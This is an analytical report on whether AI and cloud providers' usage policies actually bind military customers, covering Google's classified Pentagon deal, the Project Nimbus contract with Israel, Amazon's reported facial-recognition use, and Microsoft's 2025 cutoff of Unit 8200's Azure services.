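Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, replied to staff in a 28 April memo quoted by the Financial Times. He wrote that Google had "proudly" worked with defence departments since its earliest days, and that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. He described AI as inappropriate for the two disputed purposes, in words close to the leaked clause, but the newspaper does not quote him saying that the contract forbids them. He added that Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs".

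That last point is accurate for OpenAI and xAI, but staff can't learn from it what Google can enforce. Walker also listed earlier classified work on cyber security, diplomatic translation and veterans' healthcare. The new permission is much wider than these reassuring examples, and classified networks are also used for mission planning and weapons targeting.

His best argument was that governments already run open-source AI on their own systems, including for national security. A military that downloads such a model doesn't need a vendor's consent, so a strict clause in Google's contract could have kept only Google's AI out of surveillance or weapons. But the Pentagon presumably wants Gemini because it expects Gemini to work better than the free alternatives.

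Google does turn down some weapons work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for drone swarms, after advancing in it. The company cited a lack of "resourcing", but according to The Next Web, records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. So Google's ethics process can change what the company does when a project has a stated purpose. Google has said it weighs benefits against harms, but Turner points out that under the classified deal it can't weigh uses it never learns about.

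### The employees' letter

On the day of the signing, more than 600 employees sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter urging him to refuse all classified work. They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). By early May, about a thousand employees had signed. They argued that refusal was the only guarantee against harmful uses, which otherwise "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Classified networks are often air-gapped, or physically cut off from the internet, so the model's maker receives no record of what users ask. The employees also asked Google to disclose its current defence contracts and set up a standing ethics board with employee members, Quartz (2026) reported.

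The claim about monitoring is well supported. Google Cloud advertises "air-gapped cloud environments" for the military's most sensitive data, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Google's managers reassured staff that the deal covered "only API access", which may suggest that requests travel to Google, where the company could scan them. Turner thinks this is misleading. He guesses that Google installs servers inside a secure government facility, with no connection back to the company, which would fit the air-gapped product Google sells.

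Staff with security clearances could monitor classified use by inspecting logs on site, so the letter goes too far if it means that nobody could. OpenAI says that its own cleared staff will be involved in its deployment. Turner signed the letter but did not think Google should refuse all classified contracts. He had drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, including audits designed to protect classified information. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, referred him to senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms, but he thinks Google could then have declined the contract. Google's contract would have needed a separate clause to provide for monitoring, and none of its reported terms does so.

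### How far one source can carry a judgement

Within a day, Google or the Pentagon had confirmed three claims from The Information's source: that the deal existed, that it was an amendment, and that it permitted any lawful use. This makes the source's other claims more credible. The exact quotations also suggest that the source had seen a document.

It is less certain which document the source was quoting. The wording on surveillance and weapons closely matches the proposal that The Information had described during the negotiations. This is evidence that the wording is authentic, but it could come from a late draft rather than the signed contract, as OpenAI says happened with its own disputed paper. If "should" was changed to "shall" before signing, Bullock's conclusion would no longer hold. The Financial Times' sources confirmed the phrase "not intended for", but the newspaper does not quote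 them on "should not".

Google's behaviour is some evidence that the reported wording is accurate. OpenAI publicly denied agreeing to "minimal refusal rates". Google, facing a revolt by its own researchers, could have calmed many of them by saying that the ban was binding, but its public statement said that AI "should not" serve these purposes.

The amount of coverage adds much less. Most outlets repeated The Information, and the anonymous sources of Axios and the Financial Times may include the same person. Turner worked at Google and listed the terms on X as facts, but his post is weak corroboration because he learned of the signing from a Signal group and says that Google never announced it internally. Early summaries could also mislead. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, published before Google had commented, described a deal with no carve-outs for surveillance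 or weapons. The clause quoted in later coverage does mention both, though in weak terms.

The leak supports a fairly confident judgement that Google has shown no enforceable ban on either use. It doesn't show that Google has no protection at all, because the source disclosed only a few clauses. A definition, an audit right or a termination clause elsewhere in the agreement could matter a great deal.

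Official records have since confirmed only the broadest term. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, including Google, for "lawful operational use". Senator Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 6 July that the department had given no other details of the contracts. She asked for the full text of all eight by 20 July and an explanation of any differences between them. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for Google's classified agreement, and Google did not answer its questions.

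## Google, Amazon and Israel: leaked papers set against public assurances

Google's Pentagon terms became public when one person quoted them. Outsiders have documents written by both sides of an older Google contract with the Israeli government, and can compare them with what Google told reporters and its staff.

Israel awarded Google and Amazon the Project Nimbus contract in 2021. It is worth about $1.2 billion and gives Israeli ministries, public bodies and armed forces cloud storage, computing and AI tools, partly from data centres that the two companies built in Israel. The deal predates ChatGPT, so the disputed policies are general rules for cloud customers rather than for language models. The legal question is still whether the provider's published list of banned uses binds this particular customer.

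### Where the papers came from

The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) drew on one of the most important documents, a 63-page procurement paper that the Israeli government had published in 2021 and last updated in October 2023. Later that year, The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) added an email from a Google lawyer. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) is based on two confidential reports by Google staff, one from before the company won the contract and one from after.

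In October 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported on leaked papers from Israel's Finance Ministry, including what the outlets described as a finalised version of the contract. The Wire republished +972's article.

These papers are more convincing together than any would be alone. Google's staff were warning executives about risks, while Israeli officials were telling colleagues how well they had protected the state. The two groups were on opposite sides of the deal and agree on the main points, though either might have exaggerated. In their replies to reporters, neither the companies nor the ministry called any of the papers a forgery or a superseded draft. OpenAI, by contrast, quickly disowned the document containing "minimal refusal rates".

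| Assurance | What the papers add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli ministries comply with Google's terms of service | A confidential, adjusted version applies instead | Contradicted |
| They also comply with its Acceptable Use Policy | Israel accepted the policy, but its own requirements prevail in a conflict | Narrowed |
| Nimbus is "not directed at" sensitive military work | Classified work has a separate contract, but the Defence Ministry is a Nimbus customer | Narrowed |
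| Google will not build or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance | Nothing about Google's own conduct, and no such limit on Israel's | Left standing |
| The companies do not evade court secrecy orders | A clause reportedly requires a coded payment, but nobody has shown that either company made one | Left standing |

### Which terms of service applied

In July 2024 a Google spokesperson told Wired that the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". Google gave Time the same statement in August, and both times it linked to the public copies of the two documents. The public terms ban any "invasive" purpose and any use that could cause death or serious harm. On 30 October Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, assured staff that both policies covered everything on the company's public cloud.

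The published procurement document contradicts the claim about the terms of service. Israel adjusted each winner's service agreement under that document, and the adjusted terms are "the only terms that shall apply" to the cloud services. The Finance Ministry refused to give The Intercept a copy because the terms are "confidential", which confirms that a separate text exists. Google spokesperson Atle Erlingsson replied that the company had been "very clear" about the contract, its purpose and the policies that govern it, and that "nothing has changed", but he declined to discuss the adjusted terms.

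The public version of Google's terms of service did not govern Nimbus, though anyone who followed the spokesperson's links would have believed it did. Google might say that the adjusted terms are still its terms of service, with some edits. Outsiders can't rule out that the edits are small, since the text is secret, but a government memo written several months after the signing makes this unlikely. According to The Wire, officials wrote in the memo that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract, and that this showed they were "willing to accept our requirements".

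Google's assurance about the Acceptable Use Policy was more accurate. Israel agreed to that policy, which forbids customers from violating "the legal rights of others". But Google's staff seem to have regarded it mainly as a rule against things like sexual imagery and computer viruses. They rated the risk of a breach as "relatively low" because the government "should not be posting harmful content itself". They also reported that any conflict between Google's terms and Israel's requirements, which they called "extensive and often ambiguous", would be interpreted in the way "most advantageous to the customer".

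### How a contract displaces a published policy

A usage policy binds a customer only through that customer's contract. The contract can weaken the policy by replacing it with another text, ranking it below the contract's other terms, resolving every conflict in the customer's favour, or letting the customer rewrite the terms later. The Nimbus papers describe all four. In December 2020, four months before the award, Google lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives about the last, writing that Israel would have a "unilateral right to impose contract changes".

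Suppose a cloud company's public policy bans tracking people by their faces without their consent. Its contract with an interior ministry incorporates the policy, but a later article lets the ministry use every service for any purpose that is legal in its country, and that article takes precedence over the policy. If the ministry then tracks protesters by their faces, which local law allows, it does not breach the contract. The ban is still on the company's website and attached to the contract, and a spokesperson can truthfully say that the ministry agreed to it.

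A reporter who asks whether a policy "applies" to a customer will therefore probably hear that it does, whatever the contract allows. A more useful question is whether the policy or the contract prevails if they conflict. The provider could answer in one sentence, without disclosing a price, a security control or a military secret.

The Nimbus terms may also override the policies of companies that never negotiated with Israel. Google and Amazon each run a "digital marketplace" for Nimbus, where Israeli agencies can get other firms' software. Google's includes Foundry, a data analysis tool made by Palantir. A document about the marketplace that The Intercept reviewed provides for "no restriction of any kind, including 'permitted use' rules" on a service offered there. An AI developer that sold its model through such a marketplace could have its usage policy overridden without signing anything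 with the government using the model, although it might have agreed to this in its contract with the marketplace.

### The bar on suspending service

Even if Google's public terms had applied in full, the company would have had trouble enforcing them. Cloud providers usually respond to misuse by suspending the account. According to the leaked papers described in The Wire, the contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service or they later change their policies. A company that did so would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials were worried about foreign courts and pressure from employees and shareholders, and wanted to avoid a situation where the companies could "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it.

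This is the best-supported leaked term because an official had publicly described part of it four years earlier. Shortly after the award, reporters asked a Finance Ministry lawyer whether Google could ever stop serving Israel. He replied that under the rules of the tender "the answer is no". *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) gives the same account of the contract and adds that the companies may not refuse service to particular government bodies.

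Du Boulay thought Google would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted uses, and Nimbus falls under Israel's exclusive jurisdiction. The contract runs for an initial seven years, but Google's staff wrote that Israel could extend it to as many as 23, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel agreed not to use the services to break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the companies' technology. The copyright and resale limits protect the companies' property. The limit on illegal use works like the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term, with the customer's own law as the standard. Google's staff also understood that customers could use the services "for any reason except violation of applicable law to the Customer".

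There is a good argument for banning the suspension of services. The Bank of Israel and the Israel Airports Authority are among the bodies that must buy any cloud services they need through Nimbus, and no government would want a foreign company to be able to cut off its central bank's services because of a protest at the company's headquarters. The White House's June 2026 memorandum on military AI rests on a similar concern. But the argument supports a ban on sudden or general shutdowns much better than a ban on withdrawing one tool from one military unit. Microsoft, which has separate contracts with Israel, withdrew some of its services from an Israeli military unit in September 2025.

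Israel was a large enough buyer to choose vendors that would give up their safeguards. Du Boulay told executives that they would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Google believed the deal was then the world's largest government purchase of public cloud services. It estimated that its Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and private companies. Google and Amazon beat Microsoft to the contract, reportedly in part because they were willing to accept the terms.

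### What Google expected to see

Before Google bid, its staff wrote that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software. They recommended seeking further assurances against human rights abuses, but The Intercept could not establish whether Google got any. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired to vet the deal, advised it to withhold AI and machine learning tools from the Israeli military. Google probably could not have done so under a contract that let the government use any service in the catalogue. By 2022, the Defence Ministry had access to Google Cloud's full range of AI tools.

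The contract also led Google to set up a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances. They would train with Israeli security agencies and receive information that they could not share with the rest of Google. So a team member might learn of a misuse and be unable to tell the people responsible for Google's policies. The same could happen to the cleared engineers whom OpenAI presents as a safeguard in its Pentagon deal.

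### Was the work "not directed at" the military?

Google has often said that Nimbus is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Outlets quote this statement slightly differently. The version KQED quoted excludes only "highly sensitive or classified military workloads", which leaves room for ordinary military work.

The leaked papers support Google's assurance about classified work. Google's internal reports describe Nimbus as covering unclassified work from the Defence Ministry and from Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. Classified work would go to a second contract, code-named Natrolite. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its role in Natrolite, so the assurance may be accurate about Nimbus but still give a poor picture of Google's overall work for Israel.

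The rest of the assurance is much weaker than it sounds. Israel's Finance Ministry announced in 2021 that the project would serve "the defense establishment" as well as civilian government. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later described Nimbus to Bloomberg as a request for proposals from that ministry. The ministry did run the tender, but his description leaves out who uses the cloud. Under the terms, Google could not restrict what the Defence Ministry or Shin Bet moved onto its servers. The marketplace document expressly allows "vital systems of high sensitivity level".

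The procurement document also lists two state-owned weapons makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, among the bodies that must use Google and Amazon for any cloud services they need, unless two government committees grant an exemption. Rafael said in June 2023 that it had begun moving some "unclassified" work to Amazon, and The Intercept later reported that Google was selling cloud services to Israel Aerospace Industries through Nimbus. None of this shows that either weapons maker designs missiles on Google's servers, since it could be using cloud services for routine work such as payroll.

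Evidence of how the army used the services is more damaging. Israeli security sources told +972 that the army had made extensive use of infrastructure set up through Nimbus. A commander in the army's computing unit credited the technology companies' cloud and AI services with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. He did not separate Google's contribution from the others', so his remark does not show what Google supplied. It does show that the phrase "not directed at" excludes little, because the phrase describes the seller's intent, and a customer free to use any service may have other purposes.

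Google's spokesperson made a firmer promise in 2024, that the company would not build or deploy AI as weapons or "for mass surveillance". None of the papers shows Google breaking it. But the promise covers what Google itself does with AI, not what the contract allows Israel to do with Google's AI. In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its published AI Principles.

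### The coded payment

Israeli officials also planned for the possibility that a foreign court would demand their data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American agencies can compel a US cloud company to hand over data even if it is stored abroad, and a court can forbid the company to tell the customer. According to The Wire, the Nimbus contract gets around such a gag order with a payment called "special compensation".

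The amount of the payment identifies the country. Suppose an Italian court orders Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. Italy's international dialling code is 39, so Amazon adds zeros to make a four-digit number and pays the Israeli government 3,900 shekels within 24 hours of transferring the data. Israeli officials can tell from the sum that Italian authorities have the data, without Amazon saying so. If Amazon concludes that the gag order forbids even identifying the country this way, it pays 100,000 shekels (about $30,000), from which Israel learns that some country has obtained data but not which one.

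The payment would come too late to stop the transfer, but it would warn Israel of an investigation that a court wanted kept secret. That could make it harder for prosecutors to establish how a government had used the cloud, which few other outsiders can now do. Israeli officials noted that their demands "might collide" with US law and that the companies might have to choose between breaking the contract and breaking the law. One former US government lawyer called the scheme "awfully cute" and doubted that a court would be sympathetic. Other experts thought it might comply with the letter of the law but not its spirit.

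Google called the suggestion that it had taken part in anything illegal "false" and "absurd", and the idea that it would evade its legal obligations, in the United States or elsewhere, "categorically wrong". Amazon said it had a "rigorous global process" for handling lawful orders for customer data, and no processes "to circumvent our confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders". Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law "baseless". The ministry confirmed that both companies are "bound by stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests", but said the agreements were confidential and that it would not "legitimise the article's claims by disclosing private commercial terms".

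No one denied in these replies that the contract contains the clause. Amazon came closest to denying that it would ever make such a payment, but its statement could be true even if it signed the clause, as long as it never prepared to carry it out. Neither company answered when asked whether it had used the code.

Google's internal reports partly support the Israeli Finance Ministry papers. They describe duties to consult Israel before answering law enforcement requests and to "Reject, Appeal, and Resist Foreign Government Access Requests". Israel clearly bargained hard over how foreign investigators' requests would be handled, so a secret warning about them would be consistent with these terms. But only the ministry's papers describe the coded payment itself, and outsiders have no evidence that anyone has sent one.

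Google declined to tell +972 which of Israel's contract demands it had accepted. It repeated the statement it had given The Intercept a year earlier and called +972's article "yet another attempt to falsely imply otherwise".

### The photographs on Amazon's cloud

Most of the public argument has been about Google because Amazon has said so little. In November 2026 The Guardian reported, citing leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud so it could analyse images of Palestinians with facial recognition. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* dates the transfer to early 2024, during the war in Gaza. According to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, the photographs came from a military department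 called Rolling Stone, which holds millions of identity-card pictures. Rekognition is Amazon's facial recognition tool.

The documents do not show how accurate a match had to be, whether a person checked it, or whether any match led to an arrest. The military declined to comment. Amazon said it had no visibility into its customers' workloads, as it had said about Nimbus the year before.

That is probably true of the pictures themselves. But cloud companies generally meter their services for billing, so Amazon may well have been able to see that a military customer was running facial recognition on a very large scale. If the work fell under Nimbus, Amazon would have had little reason to ask further. Its published policy forbids customers to violate other people's legal rights, but the contract reportedly prevented it from acting on a violation, so asking could only have given it information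 that it could not use and might later have to explain.

EFF argued that Microsoft's findings about its Israeli customer should have prompted Google and Amazon to investigate and publish the results. Neither did. EFF called waiting for definitive proof "willful blindness". Alphabet's board had already advised shareholders in 2025 to reject an independent audit of how the company checks whether customers use its products for surveillance or military purposes that harm human rights, arguing that its existing oversight was enough.

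Without an audit, outsiders depend on leaks and on employees willing to speak. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, challenged the company over Nimbus. Breese reports that she helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

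## Microsoft and Israel: a restriction that was enforced

Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the right to suspend Israel's service when they won Project Nimbus. Microsoft lost that tender and went on selling to the Israeli Ministry of Defense on what it calls a standard commercial basis. On 25 September 2025 it disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit within the ministry, after journalists reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* called this the first time a major US technology company had openly imposed sanctions on Israel because of the war. Outsiders seldom see a provider apply its terms to a military customer, and in this case they can also trace what led to the decision.

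### The statement of May 2025

Unit 8200 collects signals intelligence for the Israeli army, much as the NSA does for the United States. By May 2025, according to The New Arab, the Associated Press had reported that internal Microsoft data linked the unit to several subscriptions to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Employees and members of the public were pressing the company about its military sales. Microsoft responded on 15 May with an unsigned blog post (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025).

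Microsoft (2025) acknowledged selling the ministry software, cloud services and AI services such as translation. It said its own review and an outside firm's work had found no evidence that anyone had used these products to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. These were its standard terms for all customers, which include an Acceptable Use Policy and an AI code of conduct. Microsoft summarised them as requiring human oversight and access controls, and forbidding any use that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations" or affects people in ways the law prohibits.

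Microsoft also admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, or the ministry's work on the Israeli government cloud, which other companies supply. "By definition, our reviews do not cover these situations," it wrote. It added that militaries typically use their own software or defence contractors' software for surveillance.

These candid admissions made "no evidence" a much narrower finding than it sounded. They also suggested that any misuse would be somewhere Microsoft could not look, but the recordings turned out to be in Microsoft's own data centres. The point about military software had a similar weakness, since an army that writes its own surveillance program still needs somewhere to keep the data.

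### The calls on Azure

The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published their joint investigation on 6 August 2025. They interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and The Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200 had earlier been able to store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, but with Azure it began to store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources said the project's aim was "a million calls an hour".

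The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The journalists converted this to about 200 million hours of audio, which is not a count of recordings. They said they could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft.

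Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. One officer who had served in the West Bank described searching the recordings for an excuse when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason.

According to the article, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure, and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit daily. Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had never been aware of anyone using its services to surveil civilians or collect their calls. After publication, the Israeli military denied in a further statement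 to +972 Magazine that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data.

### What the two reviews looked at

On 15 August Microsoft opened a new review, saying that The Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". It hired the law firm Covington & Burling and promised to publish the factual findings.

| | Review before May 2025 | Covington review |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Concerns from staff and the public about press reports | The Guardian's article of 6 August |
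| Investigators | Microsoft and an outside law firm it did not name | Covington, with a technical consultancy |
| Material | Interviews with dozens of employees, and documents | Financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, among other records |
| Published result | No evidence of harm or of a breach | Evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting |

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave staff the interim result on 25 September. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he wrote that the evidence included information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. That evidence is hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's statement about storage and processing.

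The investigators never opened the ministry's files. Smith said that Microsoft does not access customers' content "in this type of investigation", out of respect for their privacy. This is a good rule in general, because hospitals, banks and newspapers also keep their records on Azure, and few would stay if a press report about a customer were enough for Microsoft to start reading its files. But the rule also meant that Microsoft could not confirm what the ministry's files contained.

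A provider can still learn a good deal from its business records. Suppose its billing system shows one military subscription growing by hundreds of terabytes a month, with heavy use of a speech-to-text service. The provider knows the volume, location, product and customer, but not whether the audio is intercepted calls or training lectures. If the customer is a signals intelligence unit, and a newspaper has just quoted the unit's officers describing intercepted calls, then training lectures are an unlikely explanation.

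### Why Microsoft missed it the first time

The storage was on Microsoft's own cloud, so the blind spots Microsoft declared in May do not explain why the company missed it. The privacy rule doesn't fully explain it either, because Covington followed the same rule and found evidence.

One possible reason is that the investigators were looking for evidence of targeting and physical harm, the main public concerns that spring, and passed over a large storage account. But Microsoft also said in May that it had found no evidence of a breach of its terms, which is a wider claim than finding no evidence of harm, and the AP had already named the unit.

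A better explanation is that the people who understood the project did not tell the investigators, or that nobody asked them the right questions. Some of the Microsoft employees working with Unit 8200 were veterans of the unit. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out" after hearing that the unit had run out of space for audio files. Employees with Israeli security clearances may also have thought they could not discuss the work with colleagues abroad. Microsoft later promised clearer guidance on clearances, which suggests the clearances had caused some difficulty.

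The journalists had sources inside the unit who knew what was in the files. Smith thanked The Guardian, writing that its sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". That is true of the files' contents, but the storage figures were already in Microsoft's own records. The company reported finding them only after it faced an allegation about a specific country and unit.

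### How far to trust a review the company paid for

Covington's review has some credibility because it went against its client's earlier position, which a firm hired only to clear the company would not have done. Microsoft had said in May that there was nothing to find, and four months later it published a result that embarrassed the company.

The published findings give very little detail, though. Covington finished its work after September, and in June 2026 Microsoft released a final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Its findings about the ministry's use take up a few sentences and repeat the September announcement almost word for word. Microsoft has not published Covington's own report or said which "elements" of the reporting the evidence supports, how much data the unit stored, which AI services it used, or what Microsoft employees knew. The Decoder's *Microsoft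 tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that nobody examined the contents of the data and that the summary does not mention the staff departures at Microsoft Israel.

According to the Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, the subsidiary's general manager, Alon Haimovich, left along with senior staff in its governance department. Microsoft then put the Israeli business under the management of Microsoft France. Companies do not normally reorganise a subsidiary because of how a customer uses storage, so these changes suggest that Microsoft also found a problem with its own conduct there. Outsiders have to infer this from personnel news because Microsoft controlled both the scope of the review and what was disclosed from it.

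### What the cutoff establishes

Microsoft's terms bound the ministry in practice, and no unpublished clause in the ministry's contract stopped the company from disabling the services. Because the services ran on Microsoft's own cloud, the company also had the technical means to disable them, which Anthropic lacked at the Pentagon.

Microsoft also interpreted the terms itself. It decided that the evidence was good enough and acted while its review was still under way, without waiting for a court or for the ministry's agreement. It says that it went over the decision with the ministry and gave officials a chance to show that their use had complied, but it has not said whether they tried.

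The wording of the clause is less clear. Microsoft has stated since August 2025 that its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and Smith described this as a principle the company had insisted on for more than two decades. But when Microsoft summarised the same terms in May, it mentioned harm and illegality but not surveillance. None of its statements on the case quotes the clause it relied on. If it relied on the general ban on harm, the ministry could have argued that storing a recording harms nobody. Several news outlets reported that Microsoft had found a violation, but the company never explicitly said so. It said that the evidence supported parts of the earlier reporting and that it was acting to "ensure compliance".

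Microsoft did not detect the problem on its own, either. The unit reportedly began storing calls on Azure in 2022, so the practice went on for about three years, through one full review, until journalists described it. IHRB likewise attributes the action to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, not to internal criticism. An outsider who sees one enforcement therefore learns little about how many other breaches a provider has missed.

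It is also hard to say how much the clause itself influenced Microsoft's decision. The company had estimated that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, so enforcing the terms looked expensive. But in July, 60 investors with $80 million in shares had demanded that Microsoft examine how it monitored customers' misuse of AI. Protesters had interrupted executives' speeches, and in August some entered Smith's office. Under that much pressure, Microsoft might have dropped the customer without any clause. The terms at least gave it a reason it could state publicly and defend to other governments.

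### Where the recordings went

Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after the article appeared, by which time the unit had probably already moved the data. The Guardian's sources said the unit transferred it out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of publication, and planned to put it on Amazon Web Services, as GeekWire reported. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* gives the amount as up to 8,000 terabytes. At the conversion rate the journalists used, that would be around 140 million hours of audio.

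Israeli officials confirmed part of this account. Military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had expected the cutoff and backed up its data, and that there was "no damage" to the army's capabilities, according to Berger's *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (2025). The Defence Ministry said it had acted "through all required methods to ensure there would be no harm", as quoted in All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit’s cloud access*.

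The data's destination is much less certain. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered The Guardian's questions about it, and EFF says Amazon did not acknowledge EFF's request for information. Microsoft wrote in its June 2026 summary that the ministry "apparently planned" to move the data to a competitor, but cited public reporting rather than confirming this independently. The 3.5 million photographs that the military reportedly put on Amazon's cloud don't establish the destination, because that transfer dates from early 2024 and involved a different department.

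The unit might instead have moved the recordings to the army's own servers, in which case no supplier's usage policy now applies to them. Its officers had turned to Azure because they thought military servers could not hold so much data, but one source said buying servers would have been significantly cheaper.

Some evidence suggests that the cutoff did do damage. The Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank in Jerusalem, published a commentary saying that a button pushed in Redmond, where Microsoft has its headquarters, had "dimmed the lights in a Tel Aviv data room". The commentary was warning against dependence on foreign clouds, so it had a reason to stress the damage, just as the army had a reason to deny it. More specifically, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft's restriction was complicating the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan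 accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. His lawyers want the court to halt the authentication of six recordings. The outlet is minor, and the unit could still have all of its data even if it is hard to prove where a recording came from.

The surveillance most likely continued, perhaps with some disruption. Microsoft had promised only that its own services would not support it, and may well have kept that promise. Stopping the surveillance would have required every capable supplier to refuse, and the two largest alternatives in Israel had reportedly signed a contract that barred them from refusing.

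### Objections from both sides

Globes objected that the army listens to these calls to catch people planning attacks, and that blocking their storage could harm Israel's security. This is the strongest practical argument against what Microsoft did. It would be stronger if a sudden cutoff had destroyed data, but the unit had seven weeks and used them to preserve its data.

Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford and a former clerk at Israel's Supreme Court, is more sympathetic to Microsoft. He argues that courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies, especially after an attack, so a technology company may be the only effective check on those agencies. But he doubts that companies are well placed to judge which programmes are justified. He also says it isn't obvious why Word, Excel or Windows may support mass surveillance if Azure may not. And he argues that if providers pull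 out often, governments will stop relying on them. The White House's June 2026 memorandum on military AI reflects a similar worry about depending on vendors.

Rights groups thought Microsoft had done too little. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision and called on the company to investigate all its contracts and sales to Israel. Amnesty also joined Access Now and others in a letter published in Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025). Microsoft had disabled only "specified" subscriptions of one unit. Smith told staff that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and the company still sells software, cloud and AI services to the ministry.

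In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a complaint with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, alleging that Microsoft had processed the data unlawfully and had "obscured evidence of illegal data processing" (O'Carroll, 2025, *Complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland for allegations of "facilitated war crimes"*). A regulator would be a better investigator than a law firm working for the company, because it can demand records the company would prefer to withhold. It would still have trouble establishing what the files contained if they left the European Union in August.

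### What Microsoft changed in 2026

Microsoft announced five changes when it closed the inquiry in June 2026, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026). The company will examine national security deals more closely before signing them, reassess how it oversees security clearances in certain countries, and periodically review its policies in light of events such as a change in a project's scope. It will also give employees more guidance on acceptable use. The fifth change is a reporting channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can raise concerns anonymously.

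The first two would have been useful in 2021. A proper review before the contract might have asked why a signals intelligence unit needed a separate area of Azure, and better rules on clearances might have let someone in Israel warn headquarters. The most likely cause of the failure was that the people doing the work did not share what they knew, and the reporting channel addresses that. It will help less where Israeli secrecy law forbids employees to pass on what they know, and Microsoft says it will keep obeying such laws.

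None of the five adds routine monitoring for unusual storage or AI use by military customers, although Covington found its evidence in records of that kind. Microsoft could monitor this without reading any content. It also announced no outside audit, so it will again decide how to disclose the next finding to the public.

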